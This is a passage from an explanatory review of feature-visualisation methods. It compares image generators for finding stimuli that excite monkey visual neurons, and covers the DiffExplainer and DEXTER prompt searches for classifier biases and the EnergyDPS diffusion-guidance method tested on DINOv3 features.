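Part of the contrast may come from the length of the search. DeePSim needed more steps to overtake BigGAN in the deeper layers of artificial networks. It was also slower in PIT, where it took about 22 batches to get most of the way to its maximum, compared with 18 for BigGAN. Sessions with the monkeys lasted at most 60 batches and ended when the firing rate levelled off, so DeePSim's textures might have overtaken BigGAN's images in PIT as well if the search had been longer.

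### What the two best images had in common

For one PIT site in the first monkey, the search using DeePSim ended with a brown curved surface, and the search using BigGAN ended with a bird-like creature on grass. The bird's neck had a similar curved edge. Both sets of images caused about the same amount of firing. For a site in the second monkey, BigGAN produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, and DeePSim produced a jumble of colours with an orange-red patch in the same place.

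These are chosen examples, so Wang and Ponce also looked for shared parts across all the sites. They used AlexNet's activations at each position in the images to predict the neuron's firing and map the regions most closely related to it. Maps from the two searches on one site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for maps from different sites. They also compared the images using another network's activations. The average similarity was 0.414 for two images from the same site and 0.397 for images from different sites.

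Both differences are statistically clear but small. If the similarity scores are roughly bell-shaped, a pair of images from the same site would be more alike than a pair from different sites only about 56% of the time. The measure may miss some of the similarity, because it compares whole images and the shared part may be small. Different sites can also respond to similar things, which would raise the scores of unmatched pairs. Even so, the averages support a much weaker claim than the bird's neck example suggests, and the shared part may be hard to find for many individual sites.

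### A texture in one search, an object in the other

The brown curve caused as much firing as the picture of the bird, so the site doesn't need a whole bird to respond. By the same reasoning, it doesn't need the rest of DeePSim's texture either. The best candidate for the feature is whatever appears in both pictures, and the rest may be what each generator happens to draw around it. A researcher who had only the picture of the bird would naturally conclude that the site responds to birds.

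In the Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’* (2026), Wang warns against naming neurons too quickly, saying that calling a cell a "cat neuron" can be a trap. As with InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, a site could respond to two unrelated things, with each generator drawing a different one well. Wang and Ponce think the site more likely responds to a local feature that both pictures share, though they allow that a mixture may occur at some moments in the response. Because most sites combined several cells, the two pictures could also excite different cells near the same electrode.

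Equal firing can't separate these explanations. The table lists the possible outcomes with an experiment that would help to interpret each one.

| Result of the two searches | Possible explanations | Useful next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Equal firing, with a visible shared part | a local feature with different surroundings | show the shared part alone, then remove it from both images |
| Equal firing, nothing visibly shared | two facets, several cells, or a shared feature that people overlook | swap regions between the images |
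| Textures much higher | the object generator can't draw the feature well | search with a third generator |
| Objects much higher | the neuron needs parts in a certain arrangement, or the texture search stopped early | search for longer, then rearrange the object's parts |

Wang and Ponce's maps come from correlations between image regions and firing, so removing the shared part would be a stronger test. It would also deal with a bias that their comparison can't detect. Both generators learned from ImageNet, so both may draw together things that nearly always occur together in its photographs.

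The choice of objective matters as well. In PIT, DeePSim's images caused more firing between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and BigGAN's caused more from 110 milliseconds onwards, but their average scores over the whole window were the same. Scoring only the early firing would probably have favoured DeePSim's textures, and scoring only the late firing would probably have favoured BigGAN's objects. When the two images from a site produced similar time courses, the images tended to be more alike (a correlation of 0.29), but similarity in their average firing rates did not predict how alike they were.

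Wang and Ponce also checked whether the BigGAN searches had reached a peak, which few studies of artificial units do. In experiments that included two more monkeys, they changed the final code in 10 to 20 directions and measured the firing again. Among the directions that affected firing, 52% gave a bell-shaped curve after a successful search and 25% did after an unsuccessful one. Firing rose or fell steadily along 12% of these directions after a successful search and 36% after an unsuccessful one, a sign that the search had stopped short of a peak.

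A bell-shaped curve shows a peak among the images BigGAN can generate in that direction. It doesn't rule out a higher peak elsewhere, and in V4, textures often caused more firing than the best objects.

### Images from rival models of the same neuron

Neuroscientists can also use a model of the neuron to search for images, then show the results to the animal. This lets them use gradients, but the images depend on the model being right. Hundreds of networks now predict neurons' responses to photographs about equally well. But according to the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (October 2026), they differ greatly in how well they can be used to make images that set a neuron's firing to a chosen level.

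The group behind it had described the method and its first results a year earlier, in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They recorded from face-responsive areas in two macaques. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one given adversarial training, which makes a network resist small, calculated changes to its input. For each electrode site, they fitted a weighted sum of each network's activations to the responses to 800 photographs. At many sites, the two networks then predicted the responses to new photographs almost equally well.

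Next they took ten photographs and used each model's gradient to make 11 versions of every photograph, with predicted responses from well below to well above the original's. They showed these to the monkey the following day. In the first monkey, the correlation between intended and actual firing averaged 0.86 for the adversarially trained network and 0.47 for the ordinary one. In the second, the figures were 0.71 and 0.31. Each average covers only five sites, which the researchers had picked for their reliability.

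Images from the adversarially trained network emphasised the contours of faces, while those from the ordinary network emphasised hair and fur. The group also made images for which one network predicted high firing and the other predicted low firing. On these images, only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the monkeys' responses.

Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, extended the comparison to five macaques and ten networks, including vision transformers. Most of the networks again predicted responses to photographs about equally well. The adversarially trained ones again gave the best control, and their images looked more like shapes than textures. In *Nature Neuroscience*'s two-generator study, DeePSim's textures excited the units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 more than BigGAN's objects did, which suggests that adversarial training doesn't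 make a network resemble PIT in every way.

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why a model that predicts well can fail at control. Some properties of images, especially fine patterns, vary little from one photograph to the next. If a model gives such a property the wrong weight, its predictions for photographs lose little accuracy. But a search uses the weights to decide how to change an image, so it changes exactly that property.

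Suppose a neuron's response equals the amount of coarse contour in an image, and this amount has a standard deviation of 1 across photographs. Fine texture has a standard deviation of 0.05 and no effect on the neuron. A faulty model predicts the response as contour + 2 × texture. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.995 with the real responses, so no ordinary test would reveal the fault. A researcher then uses the model to find an image that raises the response by 5. The smallest change that raises the prediction by 5 adds 1 to the contour and 2 to the texture, which is 40 standard deviations of texture. The neuron's real response rises by only 1, because texture doesn't affect it.

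The faulty model can still accurately predict the response to images made by a correct one. A correct model would add 5 to the contour and leave the texture unchanged, and the faulty model would rightly predict a rise of 5. Wang and colleagues report the same result in the monkeys. Models that failed at control tended to add fine patterns, yet some of them could predict which of the other models' images would work.

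Further evidence suggests that the fault lies in how the models respond to small changes. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) tested many networks that predict the responses of visual neurons well and found that image changes too small for people to see could drastically alter most of the networks' predictions.

A generator such as BigGAN might have hidden this difference between the models, because it would have produced plausible objects for either one. Prince and colleagues deliberately worked without a generator, so the ordinary network's errors appeared in the images as fur and fine texture, and the monkeys' neurons responded weakly. Realistic pictures are easier to interpret, but they remove some of the signs that a model is wrong.

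The same caution applies to Bladon and Bent's images for the brain's face region, because the high activity they reported was TRIBE v2's prediction, not a brain recording. They restricted the images to coarse greyscale patterns, which should at least suppress the worst fine-texture errors.

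## Searching through text prompts: DiffExplainer and DEXTER

Unlike BigGAN, text-to-image diffusion models learn from a wide range of captioned pictures, and they can be prompted for combinations that are rare in photographs. DiffExplainer and DEXTER, both developed mainly at the University of Catania, use such a model as the generator and search for text that produces the images that most strongly activate the feature being studied.

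Both methods score a prompt by the unit's activation, or by the log-probability for a class output. A prompt earns nothing extra for describing the unit well or matching the name of a class. The text only limits which images the search can reach.

### Following the gradient back to a prompt

CLIP's text network receives a prompt as a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of numbers for each one. DiffExplainer keeps some of these vectors fixed and optimises the others. The result is called a soft prompt, because its vectors don't have to match any token in the vocabulary. In the simplest version, a single learnable vector sits between the markers for the start and end of the text.

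At each step, the computer runs the prompt through the text network, uses the resulting encoding e to steer the diffusion model from random noise to an image x, and shows that image to the classifier. If z stands for the learnable vectors, the chain rule gives

∂s/∂z = (∂s/∂x)(∂x/∂e)(∂e/∂z)

As in the 2016 generator search, the computer combines the effects of each stage, but here the text network adds a stage. The weights of all three networks stay fixed.

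Ordinary diffusion can take hundreds of steps, and the gradient would have to pass back through every one. Pennisi and colleagues therefore use a latent consistency model, a fast variant that generates an image in fewer than ten steps. They also pick new random noise at every step of the search. If the noise stayed the same, the prompt would fit that noise and no longer produce varied pictures.

A researcher can also put fixed words such as "A texture of" or "A shape of" before the learnable vectors, so that the search returns textures or shapes that raise a class's score. This is useful for a unit that responds to a surface, but the researcher has to think of looking for textures in the first place, as with the facet detectors used on CLIP.

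### Pictures that leave out the object

Pennisi and colleagues compared DiffExplainer with the 2016 generator search on CaffeNet. For the class "bee", the older method drew bees and DiffExplainer drew flowers. For "flagpole", DiffExplainer drew the US flag, and for "dog sled" it drew dogs, snow and trees but no sled. They say these pictures support their view that image generators can hide biases. But CaffeNet may respond to both bees and flowers, and the pictures alone don't show which produces the stronger response. If the bees scored higher, DiffExplainer missed the better image, though the flowers could still be a useful warning of bias.

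They also tried to detect such biases automatically, using SalientImageNet. This version of ImageNet was made using one adversarially trained classifier, Robust ResNet-50. For each class, people labelled the classifier's five most important late-layer features as core or spurious. A core feature belongs to the object, and a spurious one only tends to appear with it. For each feature, the researchers optimised a prompt, generated ten pictures, and had a segmentation model mark every pixel that belonged to the named object. If the object filled too little of the pictures on average, they counted the feature as spurious.

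For animals and other living things, this agreed with the human labels more than 80% of the time when a class's five features were all core or all spurious. Agreement fell to about 50% for classes with a mixture. Pennisi and colleagues blame the quality of the labels. But they chose equal numbers of classes with one, two, three and four spurious features, so half the features in the mixed classes were spurious, and guessing would also have agreed about half the time.

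The objective may be part of the problem. The searches in this experiment maximised the feature's activation plus the log-probability of the class, because a single feature can contribute to several classes. The searches for a class's five features therefore shared the class term, which could make their pictures alike. If the pictures reflected the class as a whole, the method would do well when all five labels agree and badly when they don't, as it did here.

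In one study, 100 computer science students rated how closely pictures resembled the highlighted parts of real photographs. DiffExplainer's pictures averaged 3.08 out of 5, compared with 2.40 for feature attack, which optimises an input image to strengthen the same feature. Pennisi and colleagues acknowledge that, depending on the random seed, DiffExplainer's search sometimes gets stuck at a local optimum and produces unclear images.

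### Restricting the search to real words

A soft prompt can't be read, so a person still has to interpret the pictures it produces. Pennisi and colleagues tried a version limited to one real word, and for "bee" it returned "a picture of flower cluster". DEXTER extends this idea to several words.

The words come from BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks. DEXTER gives it the sentence "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___ and ___ and ___ and ___". On its own, BERT would fill the blanks with words that are likely in ordinary text, so DEXTER places a learnable vector of 768 numbers in front of the sentence. The search changes only this vector, and each change alters the scores BERT gives its 30,522 tokens for each blank.

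Choosing a word is a discrete step, so it has no useful gradient. DEXTER uses Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to each word's score and selects the word with the highest total. Suppose BERT scores "flower" at 2, "insect" at 1 and "garden" at 0.5, and everything else far lower. The noise is distributed so that the method chooses "flower" 63% of the time, "insect" 23% and "garden" 14%. The diffusion model receives only the chosen word. When computing the gradient, DEXTER treats the choice as a smooth mixture of all the words, so it can estimate whether a little more "garden" would raise the activation. The estimate can be wrong, because a small step towards "garden" may raise the activation even if a picture of a garden doesn't.

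BERT and CLIP have different vocabularies, so a table of zeros and ones maps each BERT token to its CLIP counterpart. A token without a counterpart becomes a vector of zeros, which gives the diffusion model no information, and the search learns to avoid such tokens.

The main loss, which the search tries to reduce, is −s(x) for a unit inside the network and −log p(y|x) for class y. In early experiments, Carnemolla and colleagues found that the gradient reaching the learnable vector was often too weak for the search to settle. They added an auxiliary loss with a shorter path, which gives

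L = L_act − Σᵢ log bᵢ(wᵢ)

Here L_act is the main loss, wᵢ is the best word found so far for blank i, and bᵢ(wᵢ) is the probability BERT gives that word. The extra term makes BERT more likely to repeat words that have worked. It adds no separate goal, because the best words are chosen by the activation they produce.

To avoid rewarding a lucky picture, the method judges a word by its average loss across all its uses in the search. This helps less with a word used only once, since its average comes from a single picture. As the researchers describe the procedure, only a lower loss can replace the lowest so far, so a lucky word could remain the target even if its later pictures do badly.

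### From "flower" to a report about bees

The researchers' presentation slides show one search, from prompt to report, for the class "bee". The search starts with a randomly chosen target word, "human". BERT predicts "flower", so the prompt becomes "A picture of a flower". The diffusion model generates an image from this prompt, and the classifier labels the image a bee. "Flower" then replaces "human" as the target word.

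To write a report, DEXTER continues the search for up to 5,000 steps and collects 50 images that the classifier assigns to the target class. GPT-4o mini, a language model that accepts images, describes each one in a sentence. A second copy of the model takes the class name and the 50 captions, works out which attributes matter, and must end by stating whether the class is biased. In the slides' bee example, the model may be biased towards generating images that emphasise the bee's natural habitat, according to the report.

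This wording confuses the classifier with the diffusion model, which generated the habitat. The search did show that the classifier can label a picture of a flower "bee" when there is no bee in it, but not that the classifier ignores the insect. ImageNet has very few categories for flowers, so "bee" may be the best label available for a picture of one. Testing the classifier on photographs of bees against a plain background would show how much it depends on the flower.

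The report also relies only on successful pictures. If the diffusion model puts soft light and greenery in most of its pictures, the captions will mention them whether or not they affect the classifier's output. Captioning the rejected pictures from the same search would let the language model discount anything equally common in both sets.

### How often the prompts produce the class

To test the prompts, Carnemolla and colleagues chose 30 SalientImageNet classes, half with only spurious features among their top five and half with only core features. They generated 100 images from each prompt and counted the images that Robust ResNet-50 assigned to the intended class.

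| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1% | 86.4% | 64.7% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2% | 78.5% | 59.9% |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33.2% | 47.7% | 39.8% |
| DEXTER, one word, no auxiliary loss | 11.1% | 36.3% | 23.7% |
| DEXTER, one word | 34.0% | 53.9% | 43.9% |
| DEXTER, several words, no auxiliary loss | 15.5% | 8.1% | 11.8% |
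| DEXTER, several words | 63.0% | 87.9% | 75.4% |

DEXTER's full version scores 20 percentage points higher than the class name on classes with spurious features, but only 1.5 points higher on the others. This makes sense, because a prompt that describes the surroundings should help most when the classifier relies on them. Scores varied widely between classes, with a standard deviation of 31 points even for DEXTER's full version on the spurious group.

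The DiffExplainer row uses captions, so it measures how much of the result survives being put into words and is not a fair test of a soft prompt. The low score suggests that a good deal is lost, which favours DEXTER's readable prompts but gives little evidence about which search finds images that produce stronger activations.

The auxiliary loss makes a very large difference. Without it, six blanks do worse than one, although any noun that fits the single blank also fits the first of the six. Adding more learnable vectors in front of the sentence also lowered the average on eight classes, from 87.8% with one vector to 59.8% with three and 44.5% with ten.

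Even with the auxiliary loss, the one-word search misses good prompts that it could reach, so some of its failures are due to the optimiser rather than a shortage of words. Ten of the fifteen classes with core features have one-word names, such as "lion" and "cello", and those names alone score 76% to 100% in a separate per-class table. If the search had returned these ten names and scored zero on the other five classes, it would have averaged 63.7%, well above its actual 53.9%, provided that both vocabularies contain the ten words.

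A one-word search is small enough to check completely. The researchers report that generating 100 images and a report takes about 15 seconds, so generating one image for every token in BERT's vocabulary would take little more than an hour. Generating several images per word would give a reliable ranking within about a day. A researcher could then measure how far the search's result falls below the best reachable image, which nobody can know for most search methods.

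### Finding weak subgroups

A classifier can be accurate overall and still fail on an unusual subgroup. In Waterbirds, a dataset designed to test this, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so classifiers do badly on the exceptions. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, few of the people with blonde hair are men.

Carnemolla and colleagues ran the one-word search four times per class, excluding the words it had already found. It returned "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. None of these eight words names a bird, which is strong evidence that the classifier relies on the background. For blonde hair, the search returned "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

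They then used CLIP to compare each photograph with the averaged words for each class. A waterbird whose photograph was closer to the landbird words went into the weak subgroup. They then trained a new classifier using distributionally robust optimisation, which focuses on whichever subgroup has the highest loss. The table gives the accuracy on the worst subgroup and includes Bias-to-Text, which takes its words from captions of misclassified photographs, and LADDER, which uses a language model to propose possible biases.

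| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Robust training with the true subgroups | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| Bias-to-Text | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| LADDER | 92.4% | 89.2% |
| DEXTER | 90.5% | 91.3% |

DEXTER finds its words without looking at any photographs, and does about as well as the others. But its later steps need the photographs and their class labels. The accuracies are also a weak test of the words. On Waterbirds, training with the true subgroups does no better than training with any of the three automatic methods, so the words only have to be good enough to tell land from water. Someone who knew the dataset would probably have guessed "forest" and "ocean". The method would be more useful on a dataset where nobody knows the bias beforehand, or where the bias is harder to name.

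### Reports on a planted bias

FairFaces contains more than 100,000 photographs of faces, balanced across seven demographic groups. Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers to distinguish people aged 20 to 29 from people aged 50 to 59. They trained one on equal numbers of men and women, and the other on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older group.

DEXTER's reports described both classes of the skewed classifier as biased, or possibly biased, and both classes of the balanced one as unbiased. They also identified the direction of the planted bias, with men overrepresented in the younger class and women in the older. Participants gave the reports an average of 4.01 out of 5 for identifying the presence or absence of bias. But the participants already knew whether the researchers had planted a bias, so a report could score well by mentioning gender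 somewhere.

The report on the younger class mentions gender last, as a "slight focus", after possible biases in skin tone and facial features. The report on the older class also criticises its youthful appearance and lighter skin. The researchers had planted none of these other biases. They may be real properties of the classifier, tendencies of the diffusion model, or remarks a language model tends to produce when prompted about bias in faces. The captioning instructions ask for ethnicity and age whenever the subject is a person, which makes such remarks more likely. A reader who didn't know which bias had been planted would have no reason to pick gender from the list.

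The researchers also compared each report with one written from the training photographs by the same procedure, and found an average similarity of 0.90. Two reports on the same age group that follow the same template would be fairly similar anyway, so the similarity between reports on the skewed and balanced classifiers would be a useful baseline.

In a comparable test of DiffExplainer, Pennisi and colleagues paired each of six age ranges with a different ethnicity in the training data. The generated faces showed the planted ethnicities as well as signs of age. A researcher still had to notice this in the pictures, but no language model suggested other possible biases.

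### Does the content come from the classifier?

DEXTER uses BERT and the image model Stable Diffusion, which both have biases. To test whether these biases affect the result, Carnemolla and colleagues started some searches from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The average score for these searches was 76.8%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary searches. A search for "patio" that began at "head" went through "tree", "window", "house", "courtyard" and "terrace" before reaching "patio".

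This is good evidence that the starting word matters little. It doesn't test the effect of the diffusion model's biases, which are the same at every step and from every start. Testing that would require repeating the search with a different image model, as Wang and Ponce did with two generators for the same monkey neuron.

In another experiment, the researchers tested the reports by adding a few visual cues from each one to the class name and generating new images. The average score rose from 64.7% to 81.1%. Twenty classes improved, seven stayed at 100% and three got worse. Adding "young individuals and sharks" to "A picture of a snorkel mask" raised the score from 41% to 94%. For "rifle", adding people in dark clothing and sunglasses lowered the score from 85% to 68%, and the researchers accept this as a clear failure.

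They conclude that the cues reflect what the classifier uses, but some of the gain probably comes from Stable Diffusion drawing the object better. "A picture of a puck" scored 0%, and adding ice hockey raised it to 79%. The word "puck" is ambiguous, so mentioning hockey may have led Stable Diffusion to draw the right kind of puck. The largest improvement, 81 points for "miniskirt", came from adding "women wearing miniskirts", which repeats the class name. Prompts that contain the cue without the object, such as a hockey game with no puck, would distinguish between the two explanations. A better test would be to edit the cue out of real photographs, as Nguyen and colleagues did with the bird on the branch.

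### What words describe badly

DEXTER works best for things that have names, especially backgrounds and objects or people that appear alongside a class. Seas, woods, flowers and hockey players are easy to name and for a diffusion model to draw. DEXTER is less suited to textures, angles and arrangements of parts.

For the class "space bar", for example, the class name alone scored 6%, and the cues from the report, "grid layouts with framed artworks and black-and-white imagery", raised this to 57%. A plausible explanation is that rows of dark and light rectangles look like a keyboard, since the classifier is unlikely to have learned anything about framed art. If so, the pictures contained the right feature but the report described them by the wrong one, just as "dog face" was the wrong name for the invented unit that responded to a V.

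The same could happen with InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55. If Cammarata is right that it detects a V shape, a single search might return "fox", and the report would be about foxes. Repeating the search with earlier words excluded, as Carnemolla and colleagues did for Waterbirds, might add "flame" and "car". That list would suggest the V shape much better than any one prompt, although someone would still have to notice what the words have in common.

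A soft prompt's vectors can encode a surface or pattern that no phrase describes. This is consistent with a study by Carnemolla and colleagues, in which 100 online workers compared generated pictures with the parts of real photographs that a feature responds to, and chose the kind of similarity they saw. They more often reported similar shapes, colours or textures for DiffExplainer, and similar meaning or context for DEXTER. They also answered "none" less often for DEXTER. But the diffusion model learned from encodings of real captions, so a soft prompt whose encoding is unlike any of them may not produce a sensible picture. According to Carnemolla and colleagues, DiffExplainer's pictures often turn into abstract patterns.

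Neither kind of prompt can show what the diffusion model draws badly. DEXTER uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022 and struggles with legible writing, so a unit that responds to a particular word would be hard to visualise. Both methods also have trouble separating things the model always draws together. If every dog sled comes with harnessed dogs and snow, the search can't show which of them activates the unit. DEXTER also filters out sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, so it might discard the pictures that would best show that a classifier relies on bare skin.

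Carnemolla and colleagues name computing time as their other main limitation. Optimising a prompt takes about ten minutes per class on high-end hardware. At that rate, optimising one for each of the more than 5,000 channels in InceptionV1's main layers would take about five weeks.

Most of the quantitative tests of DiffExplainer and DEXTER are on class outputs, which nearly always have a name, whereas units inside a network often don't. On one such unnamed feature, Zhou and colleagues report that DEXTER reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. They also prove that restricting the search to prompts can make the resulting images less realistic.

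## Guiding a diffusion model by the unit itself: a comparison on DINOv3

DiffExplainer and DEXTER use the unit's gradient only to change a prompt. But a diffusion model builds its picture in many small steps, and a researcher can apply the gradient at each step without using text. Zhou and colleagues designed such a method and a theory of what it should produce. They compared it with MACO and DiffExplainer on DINOv3, a vision model that Meta trained on images without labels. DINOv3 has no class outputs, so they tested the methods on units that nobody had named in advance.

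### Tilting the distribution of natural images

The goal in this theory is to find a distribution of images instead of a single best one. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images. The distribution q must excite the unit to an average level of at least m while staying as close as possible to p. Zhou and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over q of log(q(x)/p(x)). It is zero when q and p are identical, and it grows as q gives more probability to images that are rare under p.

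Exactly one distribution solves this problem:

q\*(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and β sets how strongly the unit's activation counts. Setting β to zero gives ordinary natural images. The average activation rises with β, so each reachable target above the ordinary average corresponds to one value of β.

Suppose only three kinds of image exist: plain ones, dogs and V-shapes. The unit's activation is 0 for a plain image, 1 for a dog and 3 for a V-shape.

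| β | Plain | Dog | V-shape | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (natural images) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 2.92 |

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the probability of a dog by e (about 2.7) and that of a V-shape by e³ (about 20), then rescales everything. V-shapes are still slightly rarer than dogs because they were so rare to begin with. At β = 3, almost every image is a V-shape. A researcher who looked only at β = 1 might conclude that the unit responds about equally to both, so it helps to look at several values of β.

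### What the theory finds wrong with other methods

A search for the single best image finds the peak of a distribution, and when an image has many pixels, the peak can look nothing like a typical example. If each pixel varies randomly and independently around mid-grey, the most probable picture is plain grey, yet the noise practically never looks plain grey. For 1,000 pixels, the chance of getting even halfway from typical noise to grey is below 1 in 10⁶¹, according to a bound that Zhou and colleagues prove. The image that maximises a unit's activation may be just as unlike the images that usually excite it, which matters only if the researcher wants to know what excites the unit in ordinary pictures.

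Dataset search keeps the photographs above a cut-off, and a small change in the cut-off can change the selection completely. In the example, a cut-off of 0.99 keeps nine dogs for every V-shape, while a cut-off of 1.01 keeps only V-shapes. The tilted distribution changes smoothly. Zhou and colleagues also object that the selected images crowd just above the cut-off. They checked both points in a two-dimensional simulation. Raising the average activation from 7 to 7.08 changed the cut-off distribution by 0.035 and the tilted one by 0.019, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. The crowding was about half as severe for the tilted distribution at an average of 7, but almost the same for both at an average of 5.

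The tilted distribution has its own drawback, because it only has to meet the target on average. In the example, a cut-off of 0.5 gives an average activation of 1.2, and every image it keeps excites the unit. Tilting with β = 1.39 gives the same average, but 47% of its images are plain and don't excite the unit at all, while 19% are dogs and 34% are V-shapes. Its KL divergence from natural images is 1.02, compared with 2.30 for the cut-off, largely because it includes so many plain images.

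### The cost of searching only through prompts

The objection to prompts has a short proof. For any distribution q, log(q/p) is the sum of log(q/q\*) and log(q\*/p). Since q\*/p equals exp(βs)/Z, averaging over q gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q\*) + β × (average activation under q) − log Z

For q\* itself, the first term on the right is zero and the average activation is m, so KL(q\*‖p) = βm − log Z. Any q that meets the target has an average of at least m, and therefore

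KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q\*‖p) + KL(q‖q\*)

A KL divergence is never negative, so this also proves that no distribution meeting the target is closer to natural images than q\*. If q is the best distribution that a prompt can produce, then q is further from natural images than q\* is, by at least the distance of q from q\*. This extra distance disappears if some prompt can produce q\*.

Suppose the prompts can produce any mixture of plain images and dogs, but no V-shapes. To match the average of 0.63 that β = 1 gave, the mixture needs 63% dogs. Its divergence from natural images is then 0.896, which is the ideal distribution's 0.333 plus a penalty of 0.563. No mixture can average more than 1, so none can reach the target of 2.92.

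The inequality holds for any restricted family of distributions, so this weakness isn't specific to text. The inequality also doesn't show how large the penalty is for a real feature, and Zhou and colleagues don't measure it for Stable Diffusion. In practice, p is the distribution of a particular diffusion model, not of the world's images, so q\* doesn't contain anything that model can't draw.

### EnergyDPS, step by step

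Zhou and colleagues call their method EnergyDPS. It adapts diffusion posterior sampling, a technique for restoring damaged images, and needs no further training. At each step i, the diffusion model estimates the finished image x̂₀ from the current noisy image xᵢ, then removes a little of the noise to give x′ᵢ₋₁. The network under study processes the estimate x̂₀, and the computer works out how changing xᵢ would affect the unit's activation on it. It then adds a push in the direction that raises the activation:

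xᵢ₋₁ = x′ᵢ₋₁ + ζᵢβ∇s(x̂₀)

The number ζᵢ sets the size of the push at that step. Because the network receives the estimate, its input is something like a finished picture even early on, when xᵢ is mostly noise.

EnergyDPS only approximates q\*. An exact sampler would be guided by the average of exp(βs) over every finished image that the noisy one could still become. EnergyDPS instead uses the activation of a single estimate, which is roughly the average of those images. Suppose a noisy image could become either a V-shape or a plain picture, with equal probability. The estimate would be a faint V, which might not activate the unit at all, so EnergyDPS might give no push where the exact sampler would push strongly towards the V.

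Zhou and colleagues prove that the exact sampler produces q\*, and they acknowledge in an appendix that EnergyDPS "trades exactness for generality". Training a separate network to predict the correction could bring the samples closer to q\*, but every combination of feature and β would need its own network. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) instead trained an addition to a diffusion model once for each classifier. Given all the activations in a late layer, the model generates natural images that produce similar activations. These images show what the whole layer preserves about a photograph, but they don't isolate what excites one unit.

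In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues also turned off the push whenever the activation exceeded a cap. This is the same as replacing s with the smaller of s and the cap. Every image beyond the cap then gets an equal boost, so with a strong push the method approaches a plain cut-off. In the example, a cap of 1 and a large β give nine dogs for every V-shape, as a cut-off of 0.5 does. The pictures from the experiments may therefore resemble the results of dataset search more than the theory suggests.

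### One hundred features of DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues trained a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, on a middle layer of a convolutional DINOv3 using a million ImageNet images. The units were 100 of its features, chosen at random from those that activated strongly. Each feature produces a grid of activations for an image, so they combined the highest value (with a weight of 0.3) and the average of the positive values (0.7) into one score. They tuned all three methods to reach about the same activation as the four ImageNet photographs that activated each feature most.

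Two programs then scored each picture's quality without comparing it with a reference image. QualiCLIP is based on CLIP, and NRQM was designed for judging enlarged photographs. Four people and two AI models looked at sets of four pictures without knowing which method had made them. They described what the pictures in each set had in common and rated how clearly it showed, from 1 (no visible shared concept) to 4 (very clear).

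| Measure | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
| QualiCLIP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Human rating, as published | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Human rating, all four people | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5.4's rating | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini's rating | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

The published human averages seem to leave out one of the four people, since they match the scores of the other three. Including all four puts MACO ahead of DiffExplainer, but EnergyDPS still scores clearly higher than both. All six raters preferred EnergyDPS, but the people disagreed widely about how much better it was. One person scored it 0.13 points above MACO, and another scored it 2.55 points above. Their written descriptions also varied slightly less for EnergyDPS than for the other methods.

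The ratings are good evidence that EnergyDPS produces sets of pictures with a recognisable common theme. They don't show that the theme is what the feature responds to, because the raters never saw how the feature behaves on other images. A method that drew dogs for every feature would also have scored well. Asking raters to match each set of pictures to the right set of top photographs would have revealed this problem.

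Because Zhou and colleagues deliberately matched the activations, the comparison can't show which method activates a feature most strongly. It does show that DiffExplainer's soft prompts can strongly activate unnamed features. DEXTER's activation of 1.4 on one of these features may therefore reflect its restriction to whole words, or a poor search, more than a general failure of prompts. Zhou and colleagues' remaining criticism of DiffExplainer is that for many features its pictures drifted towards different subjects from those in the photographs and in the other two methods' pictures.

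The image-quality scores favour pictures that look natural, whatever the feature. Zhou and colleagues replaced EnergyDPS's diffusion model, which was trained on ImageNet, with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and they conclude that a narrow model can distort the explanation. But 0.48 is still higher than the scores of MACO and DiffExplainer, and the NRQM score of 6.74 practically equals DiffExplainer's. A model trained only on faces can hardly show 100 assorted features of ImageNet pictures well, so a high score on these measures is weak evidence that a picture is faithful.

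EnergyDPS also had a more suitable generator, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, as the transcoder was, while DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion 1.5. Zhou and colleagues argue that the lack of text conditioning puts EnergyDPS at a disadvantage, because diffusion models without text usually fit their data less well. That may be true of image quality in general, but a model trained on the same photographs as the transcoder should be better at drawing what the transcoder's features respond to. The prompt inequality doesn't apply directly to this comparison, since it assumes both methods use the same p. Running DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS on a single text-conditioned model would separate the effect of the search from that of the generator.

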